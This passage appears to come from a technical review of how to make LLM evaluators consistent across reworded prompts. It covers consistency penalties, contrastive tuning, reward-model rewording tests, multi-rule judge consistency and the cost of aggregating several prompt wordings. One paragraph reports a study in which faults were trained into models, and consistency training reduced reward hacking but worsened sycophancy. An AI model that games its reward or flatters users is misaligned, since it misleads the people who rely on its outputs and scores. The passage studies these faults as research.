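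A developer can reduce the risk by adding examples in which the verdict should change. Let $c$ be a criterion, $T_c$ the set of templates that express it, and $y_t^{(c)}$ the correct evaluation under that criterion. The loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in T_c}\left[-\log M(y_t^{(c)} \mid t(x))\right]$$

All wordings of a criterion share the same verdict, but the verdict can change when the criterion does. For example, the ice question would appear under several wordings of "Prefer the answer that gives the correct physical cause", all with verdict A, and under several wordings of "Prefer the shorter answer", all with verdict B. An evaluator that ignored the criterion would get one of these groups wrong.

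Such examples need labels for more than one criterion, which some datasets already have. BeaverTails, one of Wang and colleagues' sources, has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response with detailed instructions for something dangerous could be labeled more helpful but less harmless than the alternative.

Some evidence suggests that broad training preserves a judge's ability to follow new criteria. Wang and colleagues tested their judges on yes/no questions, including specific ones about whether a response met a user's requirements. Average accuracy rose with judge training, from 82.4% to 85.4% for the 8B model and from 78.7% to 84.1% for the 12B model.

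Selene Mini answered three questions about medical conversations, such as whether the patient used medical terminology and whether the conversation was enough to reach a likely diagnosis. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with 64% for the original Llama model, and it was more accurate on all three questions. Neither evaluator behaves like the early judges that did about as well on a new criterion with their old prompts as with prompts written for it.

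Better accuracy on new questions is still only indirect evidence that an evaluator follows its instructions, because it can improve on average and still fail to follow them when criteria conflict. A direct test would use items on which two criteria favour different answers, and would word each criterion in several ways.

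## Consistency penalties and combining several wordings

A consistency penalty is a term added to the augmentation loss to penalise different outputs for equivalent prompts. People who can't retrain the model can instead ask for the same judgement in several wordings and combine the answers.

### Penalising different outputs

For an item $x$ with correct evaluation $y$ and two equivalent templates $t$ and $t'$, a typical loss is

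$$L = -\log M(y \mid t(x)) - \log M(y \mid t'(x)) + \lambda\, D\big(M(\cdot \mid t(x)),\, M(\cdot \mid t'(x))\big)$$

The first two terms are ordinary augmentation. $D$ measures how much the model's two sets of output probabilities differ, and is 0 when they match. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to getting the right answer.

A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. This asymmetry suits comparing a paraphrase with an original wording. Sadrieh had no original wording to use as a reference, and so averaged the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence over every pair of templates.

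Sun and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned models lost accuracy on new instructions, tried a KL penalty as a remedy. GPT-4 paraphrased about 1,000 training instructions for each model. The researchers froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", a short run of adjustable vectors placed before the instruction. Their loss was

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.8 \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat y_i^{(j)},\, \hat y_r^{(j)}\big)$$

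where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss on the correct answer, and $\hat y_i^{(j)}$ and $\hat y_r^{(j)}$ are the model's probabilities for token $j$ under the paraphrase and the reference instruction. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) and BBL (a mixed set of reasoning and language tasks).

| Model and benchmark | Seen: before | Seen: penalty | Unseen: before | Unseen: soft prompt, no penalty | Unseen: penalty |
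|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | 48.1% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 47.9% |
| Flan-T5 3B, BBL | 56.1% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| Alpaca 7B, MMLU | 41.9% | 42.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Alpaca 7B, BBL | 47.6% | 47.9% | 42.9% | 43.0% | 46.6% |

Training the soft prompt on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised accuracy on unseen instructions by at most 0.3 points, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. Alpaca's drop on BBL shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3, and its accuracy on seen instructions did not fall.

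However, when the researchers trained all of Flan-T5's weights with the same penalty, its accuracy on unseen instructions fell by 3.9 points on MMLU and 8.8 on BBL. Training all the weights without the penalty also gave poor results, so the more likely cause is retraining a whole model on so little data.

### Comparing internal representations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compare the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, instead of its output probabilities. Let $h$ be the hidden state for one example, $h^+$ the state for the same example under a paraphrased instruction, and $h^-_j$ the states for examples with the same instruction but different inputs and answers. They add this term to the ordinary loss:

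$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h, h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.05. The loss falls as the representations of two wordings of the same example become more similar and as those of different examples become less similar. If the loss didn't separate different examples, a model could keep the penalty low by representing everything in the same way.

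The researchers trained Alpaca on 25 datasets and tested it on ten language tasks, using instructions it had not seen in training. They trained the comparison model on the same data for the same number of steps, but with only the ordinary loss.

| Test instructions | Ordinary loss | With contrastive term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 points |
| With misspellings | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
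| With words replaced by similar ones | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| With random characters added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points, although the figures in its table average 2.9. Accuracy also varied less among instructions of each kind. The model became more accurate on both unaltered and paraphrased instructions, but the gap between them did not shrink (1.3 points with the ordinary loss, 1.7 with the contrastive term), and the gain was smallest on full paraphrases.

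Yan and colleagues' contrasting examples changed the input but kept the instruction fixed. An evaluator would probably also need contrasting examples that change the criterion, for the same reason as in augmentation.

### A penalty on reward-model scores

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied a consistency penalty to a reward model, whose task is closer to judging. A reward model reads no evaluation instruction, so they reworded the item instead of the template, and the study provides only indirect evidence about reworded instructions.

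For a question $x$, a response $y$ with human score $s$, and a paraphrased response $\tilde y$, the researchers minimised

$$\big(RM(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. They compared this with augmentation, which replaces the second term with $(RM(x,\tilde y) - s)^2$. Augmentation pulls the paraphrase's score towards the human score, while the penalty pulls it towards whatever score the model gives the original.

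They then tested the models on 28 kinds of altered input, of which only paraphrasing was in the training data. The others included typing errors, added quotation marks and swapped formats for correct and incorrect mathematics answers.

| Questions | Accuracy on original inputs: standard → penalty | Accuracy on altered inputs: standard → penalty | Drop on untrained alterations: standard → augmentation → penalty |
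|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 12.7 → 8.3 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 13.3 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 7.4 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 19.3 → 16.6 |

The gains carried over to untrained alterations, and the penalty helped more than augmentation in every category. Oddly, the penalty helped less with paraphrases in two categories. The drop on paraphrased inputs barely changed for hard chat (6.6 points to 6.4) and grew slightly for reasoning (4.9 to 5.5).

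The drop in accuracy shrank partly because the model became less accurate on the original inputs. On hard chat, the total drop shrank by 7.9 points, 4.2 of which came from lost accuracy on the originals. On safety questions, the model became more consistent but less accurate on both the original and altered inputs. The researchers suggest that this happened because their training data had no dedicated safety examples.

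Wu and colleagues give more weight to accuracy on altered inputs, because a model may have overfitted to the original benchmark. They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. Two language-model judges preferred the penalised model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

### How a penalty can stabilise a wrong verdict

Suppose the right answer to the ice question is A, and an evaluator gives A a probability of $p_1 = 0.6$ under one wording and $p_2 = 0.1$ under another. At temperature 0, it is right under the first wording and wrong under the second. Training with a penalty of $(p_1 - p_2)^2$ and no label pulls the two probabilities towards each other. If they move by equal amounts, they meet at 0.35, and the evaluator picks B under both wordings. Agreement rises from 0 to 1, but accuracy falls from 50% to 0.

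Including the label corrects the final result, because $-\log p_1 - \log p_2 + \lambda(p_1 - p_2)^2$ is smallest when both probabilities are 1. But the penalty can still do harm along the way. The slope of this loss with respect to $p_1$ is

$$-\frac{1}{p_1} + 2\lambda(p_1 - p_2) = -1.67 + \lambda$$

With $\lambda$ above 1.67, training therefore begins by lowering the probability of the right answer under the wording that already worked. If training goes on long enough, the model still learns the labelled answer. If the label is itself wrong, both parts of the loss push the model towards the same mistake.

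Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a similar risk in models that weren't evaluators. They trained faults into open models and then applied seven consistency methods, most of which used the model's own outputs as targets. Across 108 faulty models, the consistency training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. They hypothesise that pressure to be consistent removes faults that come and go between prompts and strengthens those that are already stable. An evaluator that reliably favours long answers would have a stable fault.

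### Judging a rule alone and among other rules

A judge should also be consistent across some prompts that are not rewordings. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether AI responses broke any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Each judge considered 500 scenarios in two ways: with all the rules in one prompt, and with each rule in a separate prompt. If breaking one rule breaks the ruleset, the verdict on the whole set, $Y_C$, should satisfy

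$$Y_C = \max_i Y_{c_i}$$

where $Y_{c_i}$ is the separate verdict on rule $i$, and a verdict is 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation.

The two methods often disagreed. In one scenario, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. The share of scenarios with inconsistent judgments rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with the full set.

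Part of that rise could come from chance. The judges ran at temperature 1, and one stray "yes" among the separate calls is enough to create a violation. If a judge wrongly said yes 2% of the time, 57 independent calls would produce at least one false violation in 68% of harmless scenarios ($1 - 0.98^{57}$), compared with 4% for two calls. But chance can't explain all of it, because the verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the judge, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency in the full set.

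#### What post-training changed

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B with reinforcement learning. The reward was the estimated probability that its verdict on the full ruleset matched the one implied by the original model's verdicts on the individual rules. On held-out scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its full-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its individual-rule verdicts, so it mostly learned to bring the former into line with the latter.

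The model was trained to match its own earlier judgement, without human labels for whether a rule had been broken. The researchers note that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the full-ruleset ones. The training made the judge more consistent and possibly stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

Less expensive remedies had mixed results. Requiring judges to give a verdict on each rule before an overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Automatically revising the rules, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, made about a fifth of scenarios consistent but made 4% inconsistent.

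#### Why this is not rewording

In this experiment the rule's wording stays the same, but the text around it changes. The added text contains other criteria, which can properly affect how a reader applies the rule. For example, a rule requiring caution about medical advice might have an exception elsewhere in the document. The judge also answers a different question in each prompt, since one concerns a single rule and the other concerns all of them. The two prompts are therefore not rewordings of each other, because rewordings must have the same correct verdict on every item. Like a test of rewordings, the consistency demand compares a judge's verdicts across prompts, but it requires them to fit together logically instead of being identical.

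### Asking in several wordings

Combining answers leaves the model unchanged. Suppose five wordings of a prompt produce the scores 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 for one response. Subasic and colleagues tested four ways to combine such scores:

| Rule | How it works | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Takes the mean | 3.6 |
| Majority | Takes the most common score | 4 |
| Plurality | Takes a score only if more than half the wordings give it | No verdict |
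| Plurality with average | Uses the mean when there is no plurality | 3.6 |

These names differ from ordinary usage, in which a majority means more than half and a plurality only the largest share.

Averaging can improve the match with human scores even if no single wording improves. Suppose each of $K$ wordings has a correlation $r$ with human scores, any two wordings have a correlation $\rho$ with each other, and all their scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves the covariance with the human scores unchanged but reduces the variance to $\sigma^2(1 + (K-1)\rho)/K$. The correlation becomes

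$$r_{\text{avg}} = r\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = 0.45$, $\rho = 0.6$ and five wordings, the correlation rises to 0.55. It cannot exceed $r/\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.58 here, because adding wordings doesn't remove errors that they share. If all the wordings gave identical scores, averaging them would not raise the correlation.

#### Correlations with human scores

Subasic and colleagues found gains of about this size on the three datasets with public human scores:

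| Dataset | Original prompt | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD (match with a reference) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena (general quality) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The researchers conclude that plurality works best, but plurality has an advantage in the comparison because it discards every item without a consensus, about 41% of items on the longer scales. The discarded items are probably the harder ones, on which any method would do worse.

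Comparing only the rules that keep every item is fairer. Filling the gaps with averages lowered the correlation on Topical-Chat from 0.62 to 0.51, below the 0.55 for averaging everything. Simple averaging also did slightly better on LLM-Arena. The mixed rule did better only on UPHELD, where its published confidence interval is identical to the one for averaging, which may be a copying error. A simple average is therefore the safer default for ratings, though plurality suits a user who can send the unresolved items to a person.

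#### Would repeating one prompt work as well?

Five wordings require five calls, and five calls with a single wording might also help. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, so some of their gain could come from judging repeatedly rather than from varying the wording.

The decomposition of disagreement by Feng and colleagues gives a rough prediction. Let $W$ be the part due to wording and $C$ the part due to chance, and ignore answer order. After $n$ calls, the expected squared distance between the judge's vote shares and its average verdict over all wordings is

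$$W + \frac{C}{n} \quad \text{with one randomly chosen wording,} \qquad \frac{W + C}{n} \quad \text{with a new random wording each time.}$$

For Qwen and five calls, their figures give a distance at temperature 0 of 0.055 with one wording and 0.012 with varied wordings. At temperature 1, the distances are 0.082 and 0.073. Varied wordings should thus help much more than repetition at low temperature, where repeats are nearly identical, and only slightly more at high temperature. Subasic and colleagues used a temperature close to 0, so varied wording probably contributed to their gain.

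That calculation concerns distance from the judge's own average, which may be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) notes that more votes can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three identical requests changed four models' accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

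Feng and colleagues also compared two ways of using four calls for a pairwise judgement: two wordings in both answer orders, or four wordings with two in each order. A method that chose between the designs using earlier data came within 1.77 points of either design's accuracy in all ten settings. The choice between a single call and a vote mattered more. Their results imply that a single call was about 2.5 points more accurate than a four-call vote on 120 new items, averaged over eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. Some of those rules treated a tie as no decision, which puts voting at a disadvantage.

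### Cutting five calls to about two

Many items don't need five calls. Subasic and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict from the prompt and item whether the first verdict would match the consensus. The system keeps the first verdict if DeBERTa predicts a match and tries more wordings of the prompt if it doesn't. They report that this reduces the number of calls per item from five to 1.99 and recovers 86% of the decisions that full aggregation would make.

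Their calculation has two steps:

1. On tasks with longer scales, 37.68% of items reach a consensus after three calls, and the rest use all five. The average is $0.3768 \times 3 + 0.6232 \times 5 \approx 4.25$ calls.
2. The classifier lets 69.42% of items stop after one call, which gives $0.6942 \times 1 + 0.3058 \times 4.25 \approx 1.99$.

The second step contains a mistake. The 69.42% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognises as stable, not the share of all items. On the longer scales, the first verdict matched the consensus only 44% of the time. The classifier also wrongly passes 14.94% of unstable items. If those rates hold on these tasks, the share that stops after one call is

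$$0.44 \times 0.6942 + 0.56 \times 0.1494 \approx 0.39$$

and the average is $0.39 + 0.61 \times 4.25 \approx 3.0$ calls. That still saves about 40% compared with five calls, but only about 30% compared with stopping once three wordings agree. An average near two is plausible for yes/no tasks, but those are also the tasks on which extra wordings change the fewest verdicts.

### Training cost and cost per judgement

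A penalty costs more during training and little afterwards, while extra wordings cost more every time. If training costs $F$, one call costs $c$ and combining wordings takes $m$ calls on average, training is cheaper after

$$N = \frac{F}{(m-1)c}$$

judgements. Selene Mini's training took 128 processor-hours. At an assumed \$3 an hour that is about \$384, and with calls at \$0.001 each, training would pay for itself after 96,000 judgements compared with five wordings, or 192,000 compared with three. A benchmark with a few thousand items falls far below either figure. An evaluator that supplies rewards for training another model could pass both in a single run.

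The formula leaves out some of the computation and labor involved. A penalty requires the model's output under at least two wordings for every training example, which roughly doubles the computation of showing each example once. Someone also has to write and check the paraphrases, though combining wordings requires that too. Training can also make later calls longer. After Liao and colleagues trained Gemma, its average reasoning about a full ruleset grew from 1,600 tokens to 2,200, though this still takes far less computation than 57 separate calls.

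The choice between a consistency penalty and combining several wordings may depend on access to the model before it depends on cost. The penalties above require the model's output probabilities, hidden states or scores during training, and the ability to update weights or a soft prompt. Combining wordings requires only the ability to send prompts, so users of closed models can do it too. The calls can run in parallel, so the extra wordings need not add much delay.
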